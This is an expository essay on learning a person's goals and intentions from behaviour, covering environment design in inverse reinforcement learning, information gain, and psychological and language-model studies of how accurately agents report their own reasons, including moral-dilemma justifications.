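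No experiment can remove all ambiguity about the rewards. Doubling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to the reward in every state, never changes what anyone does, and no experiment rules out a reward of zero everywhere. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. They consider it superficial, since someone who counts his money in cents has the same incentives as someone who counts it in dollars. The right environments can remove the remaining ambiguity, which they call experimental unidentifiability. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y, which lies on some of the shortest paths. Adding walls that put x at least 11 steps away and y at most 4 reveals that the agent prefers y when x is that far away.

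If the learner can build any environment it likes, it can remove all the experimental ambiguity quickly. Amin and Singh give a procedure with two stages:

1. The learner pairs off the states and lets the demonstrator either stay where he is or move to the partner state. His choices eliminate half of the candidates for the best state. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each new environment halves the list. The same method finds the worst state.
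2. In each remaining state, he can either stay or accept a gamble between the best state and the worst. The learner adjusts the odds after each choice, halving the range in which his point of indifference can lie. Again, it does this for every state at once.

The number of environments therefore grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error the learner will tolerate. With 1,000 states and a tolerated error of one hundredth of the difference in value between the worst and best states, the learner needs about 10 environments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 for the gambles.

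Such a learner could also separate means from ends by building a state in which the birds have flown away but the seed is still lost. No farm allows this much control, and Amin and Singh call it unrealistic, so they also study a learner that must choose from a fixed list of environments. For each environment, their greedy method finds the least helpful policy the demonstrator might have, meaning the one that would eliminate the smallest volume of consistent reward functions. It picks the environment where that volume is largest, then repeats.

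The greedy method looks only one step ahead, but it can fall only so far short of the best strategy, because an experiment never eliminates more after other experiments than it would have before them. If the best strategy can guarantee to eliminate a certain volume with n environments, the greedy method comes within ε of that volume with at most n ln(V/ε) environments, where V is an upper bound on the starting volume. When ε is 1% of V, the greedy method needs at most about 4.6 times as many environments as the best strategy.

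Amin and Singh tested an approximate version on simulated agents in a 10-by-10 maze, where the learner chose the walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the others were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many variants misjudged some square by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27 with the greedy method and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. This difference matters because an error of 0.97 is nearly enough to make a square worth 1 look worthless.

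### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and a learner rarely sees what they would do in every state. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) instead assumes noisy rationality and needs only a few recorded runs from each environment. It also uses a different rule to choose environments. For each environment, the learner finds the policy that would lose the least reward compared with the best policy for each reward function it still considers possible, averaged over those functions. It then picks the environment where this smallest average loss is largest, which is where it would do worst with its current knowledge.

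In their first experiment, a simulated expert walked to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. Watching the expert repeatedly in one maze could reveal only the nearest goal. When the learner chose where to put obstacles, it located all three goals and most of the lava after three mazes, with two runs in each. Randomly placed obstacles did not achieve this, and some blocked the way to the goals altogether.

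The results were less clear in continuous tasks, which included a maze and three simulated robots with varying body features and gravity. The table shows performance in new environments under the learned reward, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task | Environments chosen by the rule | Environments chosen at random | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
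| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing environments by the rule did better than using a single one in all four tasks, but better than random choice in only two. The averages come from five or ten runs, and the results varied a good deal between runs. Most of the benefit seems to come from simply having several environments. On Swimmer, a system that copied the expert's actions scored 130, so a learner does not always need to know the reward.

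Villin, Freihaut and colleagues have since developed a method with mathematical guarantees in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It measures how sensitive the expert's policy in each environment is to small changes in the reward. An environment is informative if the expert's policy there is sensitive to parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. The learner first goes through all the environments in turn to get a rough estimate, then repeatedly chooses the most informative one. After the first phase, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.

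In a test with 100 random mazes, choosing the most informative maze from the start needed only 20 demonstrations to match the result of going through the mazes in turn with 100. The guarantees do not cover this version because it skips the initial phase they require. Choosing between environments did not help when they all revealed the same things about the reward.

The method often selected mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues had described such mazes as yielding no information. But the expert in the later work is a program that moves at random when all the squares it can reach have the same reward, so its random movement shows that they do. A person in a maze with no way out might instead give up, or look for a gap in the wall. Whether such behaviour is informative therefore depends on how accurately the learner's model describes the demonstrator.

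Villin and colleagues also prove that the learner may do badly in a new environment if success there depends on a part of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations do not reduce this error. For example, if birds on a farm settle only on sown fields, demonstrations there cannot show whether the demonstrator wants to guard the seed or dislikes birds.

### How much is one answer worth?

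A learner can compare possible questions by their expected information gain. This requires a measure of uncertainty, and the usual one is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the hypotheses, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy afterwards, with each answer weighted by its probability. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also selects environments by expected information gain.

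Suppose that after seeing the tractor cross the field, the learner assigns probability 0.4 to hurry with regret, 0.3 to hurry with indifference, 0.2 to saving the seed and 0.1 to wanting the birds gone. Its uncertainty is 1.85 bits. The table shows what a man with each motive would choose in some test situations, if he always does what he prefers and picks at random when he has no preference. The tractor can drive over the netting, and the quiet tractor is as fast as the noisy one.

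| Situation | Hurry, regret | Hurry, indifferent | Saving the seed | Wants birds gone | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flock had already gone | Field | Field | Road | Road | 0.88 |
| The seed was under netting | Field | Field | Road | Field | 0.72 |
| Quiet tractor on offer, learner watches | Quiet | Either | Noisy | Noisy | 0.69 |
| Quiet tractor on offer, learner asks | Quiet | No preference | Noisy | Noisy | 1.57 |

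If the flock had gone, he would cross with probability 0.7. Since each man's answer is certain, the gain equals the uncertainty in the answer, 0.88 bits. The netting divides the probabilities less evenly, 0.8 to 0.2, so its gain is smaller.

The quiet tractor is different because the indifferent man may take either. If the learner only watches, it sees the demonstrator take the quiet one with probability 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55. The uncertainty in that result is 0.99 bits, but 0.3 bits of this come from the indifferent man's random choice and carry no information about anyone's goal, so the learner gains 0.69 bits. If the demonstrator can truthfully answer "no preference", the three possible answers have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the learner gains 1.57 bits.

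This situation is therefore the least informative of the three for a learner that watches and the most informative for one that asks, because an indifferent man can say that he is indifferent, but a single choice doesn't show it. A watching learner could make up for this by repeating the offer, since a man who chooses at random takes the quiet tractor five times in a row only about 3% of the time. This would not work if he chose once and then stuck to his choice out of habit.

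The gain from a question depends on what the learner has already asked. The netting question gives 0.72 bits on its own but only 0.28 once the learner knows what the demonstrator would have done without the flock, because it then only separates the seed-saver from the man who wants the birds gone. The order also affects how many questions the learner needs. If it starts with the flock, it always needs a second question to identify one of the four men. If it starts with the quiet tractor, it needs the netting question only when he prefers the noisy one, so it asks 1.3 questions on average.

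Information gain treats all distinctions as equally important, whereas the rule that Kleine Buening and colleagues use picks the situation in which a learner acting on its present beliefs would lose the most reward on average. With the values from the earlier table, that loss is 0.6 on a morning without birds, but only 0.4 when choosing between the tractors or deciding whether to cross netted seed. Unlike information gain, this rule therefore selects a morning without birds as the test for the farmhand. That choice makes sense if the learner's main purpose is to drive well on his behalf, but the question about the quiet tractor is better for finding out what he intended.

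### What the learner has to assume about him

The learner must know what the demonstrator believes, as with the farmhand who thought the road was flooded. A seed-saver who expects the flock back at any moment may cross an empty field and look as if he were in a hurry. A situation described in words can include such facts, for instance that the birds have left for the day, but the demonstrator still has to accept them. A farmhand who doubts that any quiet tractor could be so fast will answer about a different situation from the one described.

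He must also act nearly as well as he can by his own standards. The figures in the table assume that he always does. If he is noisily rational, with the values used earlier, the gain from a morning without birds falls from 0.88 bits to 0.48, and the gains from the netting and from watching him choose a tractor both fall to 0.32. The learner can allow for noise of a known kind by asking more questions. Mistakes that its model does not include are worse, because they bias the result. Villin and colleagues show that if the model of the expert is wrong, their guarantees still hold, but with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best policy.

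The demonstrator's goals have to stay the same between the demonstration and the test, just as they do when a learner uses one morning's drive to interpret another. Asking him what he would have done on the morning of the demonstration avoids this assumption, provided he remembers how he saw things then.

Finally, knowing that the situation is a test must not change the demonstrator's choice. An indifferent man may choose the quiet tractor because he thinks a considerate person would. If half of the indifferent men do this, the gain from asking falls from 1.57 bits to 1.11, even if the learner knows about the habit. If the learner doesn't know, it will be certain that anyone who chooses the quiet tractor regretted disturbing the birds, although the correct probability is 0.73.

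### Why some situations should stay imaginary

Testing the farmhand on a real morning without birds is harmless because there are none on the field to disturb. Offering him a real choice of tractors could do slight harm. With the probabilities above, he takes the noisy one with probability 0.45, and the birds fly off again. This matters little for birds, but the same kind of test on someone who may have meant to hurt a person would give him another chance to do it, and the injury would be the evidence of his intent. Staging Kamm's case of the surviving civilians would mean putting them at the army's mercy and waiting to see what it did.

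The rules for choosing informative environments do not prevent this. The volume of excluded reward functions and the expected information gain both depend only on what the learner finds out, not on whether anyone is harmed, so somebody has to remove the harmful environments from the list before the learner chooses. Staging a fake danger would avoid the injury, but it would require deceiving the demonstrator, and if he saw through it he would know it was a test.

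The learner should therefore describe or simulate harmful situations, even though people do not always choose as they imagine they would. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how a system can search for useful simulated situations. The system keeps a probability distribution over how much the person values each feature of a robot's path, draws contrasting sets of values from it, and computes the best path under each. It then looks for the pair of paths with the largest expected information gain, and the person chooses the one they prefer. The system also searches over changes to the scene, such as moving objects on a table or turning grass into gravel, to find a scene in which the best pair is more informative.

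They tested this with 25 people, who answered six questions per task about paths drawn as arrows on a picture. In a task about carrying coffee across a table, the median correlation between the learned and correct rewards was 0.97 with the system's questions, 0.75 with questions from randomly varied scenes, and 0.51 with a method that kept the scene fixed. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. In a delivery task, the correlations were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38, and the system's result differed significantly from both of the others. Participants also found the system's questions less demanding.

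This is good evidence that people can answer questions about simulated scenes. It is weaker evidence about intentions, because the researchers told the participants what to prefer, and they judged a robot's paths rather than their own past actions. For the farmhand, a simulation could also include the morning when the seed is already spoiled but the birds are still feeding, a case the learner might otherwise wait years to see.

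## How well do people know why they acted?

The tables of answers for the farmhands assumed that each man knew what he was aiming at. He might not. Psychologists have caught people sincerely giving reasons that could not have been theirs, but they have also found people who describe their own decisions better than a careful onlooker can. (People sometimes mislead on purpose too, though the participants in these experiments had little to gain by it.)

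### What a true answer would be

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called an action intentional if the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it, where "why" asks for the person's reason. The question does not apply if he did not know he was doing it, or if his leg simply jerked. It still applies if he answers "No particular reason."

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is asked why he is moving his arm up and down, and he says he is working a pump. He is pumping to fill a house's water tank, and he is filling the tank because he knows the water is poisoned and wants to kill the people inside. Each answer gives a further purpose, until he reaches something he wants for itself.

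Truthful answers of this kind would tell a learner which effects were ends, which were means, and which were neither. The seed-saver would say the aim was to scare off the birds, and that this was to save the seed. If the learner asked the man in a hurry why he disturbed the birds, he would say that he wasn't trying to.

Anscombe also held that a person knows what he is intentionally doing without observing himself. The man at the pump does not need to watch his arm to know that he is pumping. This gives him an authority about his action that an onlooker lacks, although he can still be wrong about whether any water is reaching the tank.

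Donald Davidson made the question harder in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) by pointing out that somebody can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not have done it for that reason. The farmhand may be late and also know that the birds are eating the seed. Both are reasons to cross, but perhaps only the first moved him. Davidson argued that the reason he acted for is the one that caused him to act. In a later essay, he added that the reason has to cause the action in the right way. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His wish caused the fall, but he did not let go for that reason, or on purpose at all.

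A demonstrator's stated reason can be false in two ways. He may never have had it, or he may have had it but it didn't affect what he did. The second mistake is hard to detect because everything he says about his thoughts at the time may be true. One way to look for it is to change the supposed cause and see whether people act differently, which is how most of the experiments work.

### Causes that people miss

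Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected the classic evidence against self-knowledge. In one of their own experiments, they showed 52 passers-by in a shop four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

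In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "Name a detergent". Learning "ocean-moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the share of students giving the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. They remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

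People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons infer what would plausibly cause somebody to act that way, rather than remembering how they decided. A guest who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have worked out why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he disliked was there. On this account, his explanation is correct whenever the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

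Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea in an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe. Women read a long file about a job applicant. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee during her interview. The women judged the applicant in four respects and said how much each detail had affected each judgement. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such details would affect somebody's judgement. The table gives correlations, which are 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

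| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports compared with the real effects | Readers' reports compared with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers correctly reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everybody knows what ought to count, but had almost no idea what influenced their other three judgments. For all four, they gave roughly the explanations an outsider would have given. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

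The main problem with this evidence is that it concerns groups, while the participants were answering for themselves. If learning a word pair raises the share who say "Tide" from 10% to 20%, about half of those who say it would have said it anyway. A student who credited his mother's detergent may have been one of them. Even if the word pair did influence him, he might not have thought of Tide unless his mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more.

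The correlations in the table also compare averages over only five details. A later reanalysis of the experiment found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking. Adair and Spinner (1981) argue in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* that the results do not hold up when checked for demand characteristics, which are hints that let participants guess what the experimenter expects. They also think the comparison with outsiders confounds the test. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

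Another weakness of the stocking experiment as evidence about reasons is that position on a table can cause a choice but is almost never anyone's reason for one. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may hold off on choosing items they see early. If this habit led a shopper to believe that the last pair was the finest, and she picked it because of that belief, "It was the finest" would correctly answer Anscombe's question, even though the belief was false and she did not know where it came from. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that sceptics test whether people know the causes of their decision process and then conclude that people do not know the process itself.

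A learner that took her answer to be complete would still do badly, because she would probably choose the pair on the right again tomorrow. The experiments are good evidence that people overlook influences that do not look like reasons, but weaker evidence that people misreport what they were trying to do.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the 15 rounds, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

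Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. Participants noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but still no more than 27% immediately.

Most participants went on to explain the choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Such a reason cannot have produced the original choice, so it is a clear case of confabulation, which means sincerely giving an explanation made up after the fact. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had really chosen, such as that the woman was smiling when the one in the photograph looked solemn, so part of the original reason had evidently survived.

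Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between people's explanations of their real choices and their explanations of photographs swapped in for those choices. If that holds generally, a confident and detailed answer is about as likely when the reason is invented as when it is true, so a learner should not trust a demonstrator more because he sounds sure.

The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas that shoppers had just chosen, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. Vogel, in a thesis on choice blindness, reports that people miss false feedback even when the experimenter has told them to look for it.

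Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is normal and that truthful reporting is what needs proof. Their experiment does not show that much. Somebody holding a photograph will naturally look at it while he explains why he chose it. If the photograph has been swapped, he will find the wrong reasons, but if it has not, the features he notices may well be those that attracted him a minute ago, so his explanation can be true.

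The experiment is a reason for a learner to describe the demonstration carefully. If the learner tells the farmhand that he drove at the flock when he actually drove past it, he may accept the false description and explain why he drove at the flock.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with one change. For two of the three swaps, they asked for reasons in the usual way, and participants noticed about as rarely as before. For the third, they handed the photograph back face down and interviewed the participant before he could look at it. The interviewer took him back to the moment of choosing and asked what he had been seeing, hearing and feeling. Whenever he drifted into general remarks or justifications, the interviewer returned him to that moment. After this interview, participants noticed 80% of the swaps.

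Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can access their decision processes with expert help. But noticing a swap only requires remembering which face one chose, so a participant could notice it and still be wrong about what drew him to that face. The interview also took place before he saw any misleading evidence, and that order may have helped as much as the questions did. A learner could copy both by asking the farmhand to recall the drive before showing him a recording of it.

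### Reports that match the choices

Another way to test self-knowledge is to calculate from a person's choices what mattered to them and compare this with what they say. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices, each between two rental homes. Each home had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

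Afterwards, the participants rated how much each attribute had counted, ticked those they had cared about and selected the one that had mattered most. They also said whether they had used certain shortcuts, such as deciding everything on a single attribute or giving equal weight to every attribute they considered.

The researchers then fitted models to the choices. In the fullest model, a home's value is

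w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where x is how the home scores on an attribute and w is the weight the person gives it. The model treats the person as noisily rational. Other models simplified the weights or the scores to represent the shortcuts. Earlier research had assumed that everybody used the full sum, but it was the best description of only 40% of participants, so some people who described their decisions correctly would have looked as though they were wrong.

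Morris and colleagues correlated each person's nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The average correlation was 0.80 when everyone saw the same set of homes and 0.86 in a repeat where each person saw a different set. It was 0.57 in a third study, where people chose between real films and later had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

About half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, and they could score a perfect 1 by naming it. Excluding these people, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were worse at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% got the whole combination of shortcuts right, when guessing would give about 17%.

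Participants could have reported their weights accurately without introspection, by working them out from the choices they remembered or by saying what people usually want in a home. To check, Morris and colleagues paired each new observer with an earlier participant. The observer saw the same pairs of homes or films, along with the participant's choice in each pair, and had to click on that choice. Observers then reported the participant's weights and earned more money for greater accuracy, a bonus the original participants did not have.

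The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower for homes (about 0.63) and 0.25 lower for films (about 0.32). The people who made the choices evidently knew something that the choices did not show. This is a harder comparison than Nisbett and Wilson's, because their outsiders had only a summary of the situation.

Participants might still have drawn on private knowledge, such as memories of other homes they had liked, rather than on introspection. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with experience of choosing homes or films did not report more accurately, and observers did no better when they resembled the participant in traits such as age and background. Either way, the demonstrator can tell a learner something it would not have inferred.

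Experts had not expected this. The researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior academics were the least accurate, with an average prediction of 0.32. The experts' average prediction about shortcuts, though, was almost exactly right.

### Why reports about schools were less accurate

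Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion a year earlier. Their participants imagined choosing a high school for their children. Each made 14 choices among three schools that differed in seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. They then rated each attribute's importance from 1 to 9 and said what percentage of their decisions had depended on it.

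Cash and Oppenheimer estimated how much each person valued every level of each attribute. They calculated an attribute's weight as the gap in value between its best and worst levels, as a percentage of the total of these gaps for all attributes. Across four studies, these weights correlated on average at 0.45 to 0.54 with the percentages participants stated, and at 0.34 to 0.40 with the importance ratings. If participants had followed their stated percentages, they would have chosen a different school in 16% to 21% of cases.

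Parents of teenagers did no better than other people. Participants also did no better when each school came with an overall grade from a fictional rating website, which they could have followed instead of weighing everything themselves. They relied on this grade more than they realised. Depending on the condition, it had 12% to 17% of the weight in their choices but only 6% to 12% in their reports.

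Fourteen choices are too few to estimate anyone's weights exactly, so even perfect self-knowledge would not produce a correlation of 1. To see what it would produce, the researchers simulated respondents who applied the participants' stated percentages without error, then estimated their weights from their choices in the same way. In the first study, the average correlation was about 0.79 for the simulated respondents and 0.52 for the human participants.

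The two sets of experiments differ in many ways that could affect the results.

| | Morris and colleagues | Cash and Oppenheimer |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per person | 100, between two options | 14, among three options |
| Attributes | 9 | 7, or 8 with the overall grade |
| What the correlation compares | One person's attributes with each other | Different people's weights on one attribute |
| Decision methods allowed for | Weighted sum and common shortcuts | Sum of separate values |
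| Average correlation | 0.57 to 0.86 | 0.34 to 0.54 |

The most important factor may be whether the correlation is calculated within each person or between people. Suppose Ann's choices imply weights of 60, 30 and 10 for a school's graduation rate, test scores and spending, while Ben's imply 50, 40 and 10. When asked, Ann reports 50, 40 and 10, and Ben reports 60, 30 and 10. Each puts the attributes in the right order, and the correlation within each person is 0.92. But comparing the two people on graduation rate shows that their reports are backwards, because Ann gave it more weight than Ben did and said she gave it less.

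Knowing what most people care about is therefore enough to score fairly high by the method that Morris and colleagues used, but not by Cash and Oppenheimer's. Observers share this general knowledge, so the 0.17 and 0.25 by which they fell short measure what people know about themselves in particular better than the headline figures do.

The number of choices also matters, because with 100 choices the fitted weights are more precise and participants have more chances to notice patterns in their choices. Morris and colleagues told people to watch how they were choosing. They also collected reports in three formats and combined them using the same probabilities for each decision method as they used for the fitted weights. This suits people who used shortcuts, but other ways of scoring gave similar results.

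Cash and Oppenheimer's simulation accounts for the small number of choices, but probably not for everything else that could lower the correlation. Their simulated respondents always picked the school with the highest total. A real person who knew his weights perfectly might sometimes choose on a whim or use a shortcut, which would bring his correlation below 0.79. The gap between 0.52 and 0.79 therefore probably exaggerates people's ignorance, though it is hard to say by how much.

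None of this explains why film choices gave 0.57 when home choices gave up to 0.86 under nearly the same procedure. People may find it easier to tell how much they care about kitchen size than about the quality of a film's dialogue. Calculating both kinds of correlation from the same data would show how much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from the statistics. Until somebody does this, it seems reasonable to think people know roughly which listed attributes mattered to them, but know rather less about how their weights differ from other people's.

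Both groups of researchers gave participants a list of attributes and asked about choices they had made minutes before. Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to get worse with delay, because people forget what was there at the time and fill the gap with something plausible. A farmhand asked a week later, with no list, may well give a less accurate report than any of these participants.

### When the demonstrator is a language model

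Language models can also act as demonstrators, and an experimenter can decide in advance what their true weights should be. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two of OpenAI's 2024 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on examples of choices by 100 imaginary characters. One character chose between flats, for example, and another between refrigerators, each following random weights on five attributes that the training examples never stated. The researchers used the models' later choices to estimate the weights they had learned, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense could not explain the result. Further training on correct reports for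 half of the characters raised the correlations to about 0.75 for the other half. It also improved the models' reports about choices for new characters, for whom they had not been trained to have particular preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models looked inward. Learning to choose in a certain way may also have taught the models to describe themselves correctly. The results are encouraging for a learner that questions such a model, but they cover only attribute weights, and improving the reports this way requires somebody to know the right answers for the training examples.

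### How much an effect counted, and what it was for

Even a perfectly accurate weight may not show why a feature matters to someone, and systems that learn only which features matter have the same limit. If the list the farmhand is given does not mention the seed, he should rate the birds' flight as very important whether he simply wanted them gone or was protecting the crop.

The weight narrows the possibilities a little. A man who regretted disturbing the birds should give their flight a negative weight, and an indifferent man should give it none. But a positive weight does not prove that someone aimed at the effect. The teacher who was glad that a fair grade would hurt Pat might give her distress a positive weight, even though he marked the essay on its merits.

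Adding the seed to the list would let the seed-saver answer correctly, but the learner could not check his answer by the method Morris and colleagues used. They could fit separate weights to a home's size and its kitchen because the two varied separately across choices. If the birds' departure always saves the seed, the learner cannot fit separate weights to compare with the seed-saver's report until the learner finds or describes a case where only one of the two happens.

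People might be better at reporting what an effect was for than how much weight they gave each factor in a choice. A man driving birds off a field has to keep them in mind, because he steers towards them and turns back if some settle again. But someone can choose a flat without knowing how much weight they gave the kitchen. Anscombe's view that we know what we are intentionally doing without observing ourselves also gives this some support.

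There are also reasons to expect the opposite. "I was saving the seed" is the kind of plausible explanation that Nisbett and Wilson think people produce after the fact, and it would come easily to a man who had been in a hurry and only afterwards noticed what the birds were eating. If he had thought about both the time and the seed before he turned into the field, he could remember those thoughts perfectly and still not know which of them had made him act. This is Davidson's question, and answering it requires identifying a cause, which is what people did worst at in the experiments with stockings and word pairs.

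No one in these experiments was asked whether an effect of their action was a means or a side effect. A learner therefore can't use 0.86 or 0.34 to judge how far to believe the farmhand when he says why he was driving at the birds.

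## Can people state the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect?

A learner may want to know a demonstrator's moral rules as well as his goals. For example, the farmhand might think it worse to frighten birds on purpose than to disturb them on the way to a gate. The learner could ask him to state his rules, or describe particular cases and ask whether each is permissible. Experiments with moral dilemmas suggest that these methods give different results. On average, people judge harm more severely when it is a means than when it is a side effect, but most cannot state this distinction.

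### Judging first and explaining afterwards

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, asked visitors to a website to rate what somebody did in each of 32 short stories, from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). They formed 18 matched pairs from these stories, six for each of three principles. The stories in a pair differed only in whether the person caused harm by acting or by failing to act, whether he touched the victim, or whether the harm was a means or a side effect.

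In one pair, Evan and Dennis can each save five people from a runaway boxcar by pulling a lever that drops a man from a footbridge into the boxcar's path. Evan drops the man so that his body will slow the boxcar. Dennis's lever sends the boxcar onto a side track, away from the five, and the man falls in front of it there as a side effect. Evan is also paired with Frank, who pushes the man off the bridge by hand, and with Jeff, who lets him fall by not pulling a lever.

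The 332 participants rated the side-effect story as significantly more permissible in all six pairs of this kind, by an average of 0.24 to 1.12 points. The other two principles also held, except in one contact pair, where the difference was not significant.

The researchers then showed each participant up to five pairs of stories that the participant had rated in line with the principle. They put the two stories side by side, reminded participants which one they had rated more permissible, and asked them to justify the difference. They counted a justification as sufficient if it mentioned any factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings. The table gives the share of justifications with each feature, and one justification could have several.

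| Justification | Action or omission | Contact or none | Means or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Gave a principle that did not fit the ratings | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Expressed uncertainty about how to justify them | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Gave an alternative explanation | 10% | 32% | 29% |

In an alternative explanation, a participant claimed to have made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button, or appealed to facts that were not in the story. Some of these claims may have been true, but if they all were, they should have been equally common whichever principle the pair tested. Instead, they followed 9% of the judgments on means and contact pairs and 5% on action pairs. Cushman and colleagues conclude that some participants were confabulating.

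Chance does not seem to fully explain the low figure for means and side effects. Some people's ratings fit a principle by accident, and these people have no principle to report. Accidents account for more of the ratings that fit when the real difference between two stories is small. The means pairs did show smaller differences than the action pairs, with an average standardised difference of 0.28 compared with 0.45. However, the average for the contact pairs was only 0.32, and participants explained those almost twice as often as the means pairs. The gap between the principles also remained when the researchers adjusted for the size of the difference.

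A sufficient justification does not show that participants had the principle in mind when they gave their ratings, because they could have worked it out afterwards by comparing the two stories. The method is therefore better at showing that people lack a principle than that they reason from one. The 32% is also more striking given that participants had both stories in front of them.

Physical contact was different because people could often name it but did not want to defend it. One participant decided he had been fooled because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man, and added, "that view is hard to justify now".

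### Ned and Oscar

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, used the same website to test two stories that resemble the loop case from the formal models of intention. Ned and Oscar can each throw a switch to turn a runaway train onto a side track before it reaches five men. Ned's side track has a heavy man on it, and hitting him will slow the train enough for the five to escape. Oscar's side track has a heavy object that will slow the train, and a man is standing in front of it. Of those who read one of these stories first, 56% said it was permissible for Ned to throw the switch, and 72% said it was permissible for Oscar.

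(Hauser was later the subject of misconduct findings, but the Federal Register's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2012) lists only work on monkeys and names neither of these papers. Cushman, Young and a colleague coded the justifications in both.)

When people read both stories in one session, only 5.8% judged them differently, probably because the stories look so alike that people repeated their first answer. To find more people who distinguished them, the researchers wrote to participants who had read only one story and had said either that Ned may not throw the switch or that Oscar may. The 207 who replied judged the other story an average of 20 weeks after the first, and 68 of them permitted Oscar's action but not Ned's.

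The researchers asked these 68 people to justify the difference, and set aside 45 answers because they were blank or added something to the story. Only three of the remaining 23 (13%) were sufficient. With so few answers, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 34%. Discarding two thirds of the answers is also questionable. For example, the researchers discounted an answer for adding that a man's body cannot stop a train. Someone who believed this while reading about Ned had a good reason to forbid the switch, and reported it correctly.

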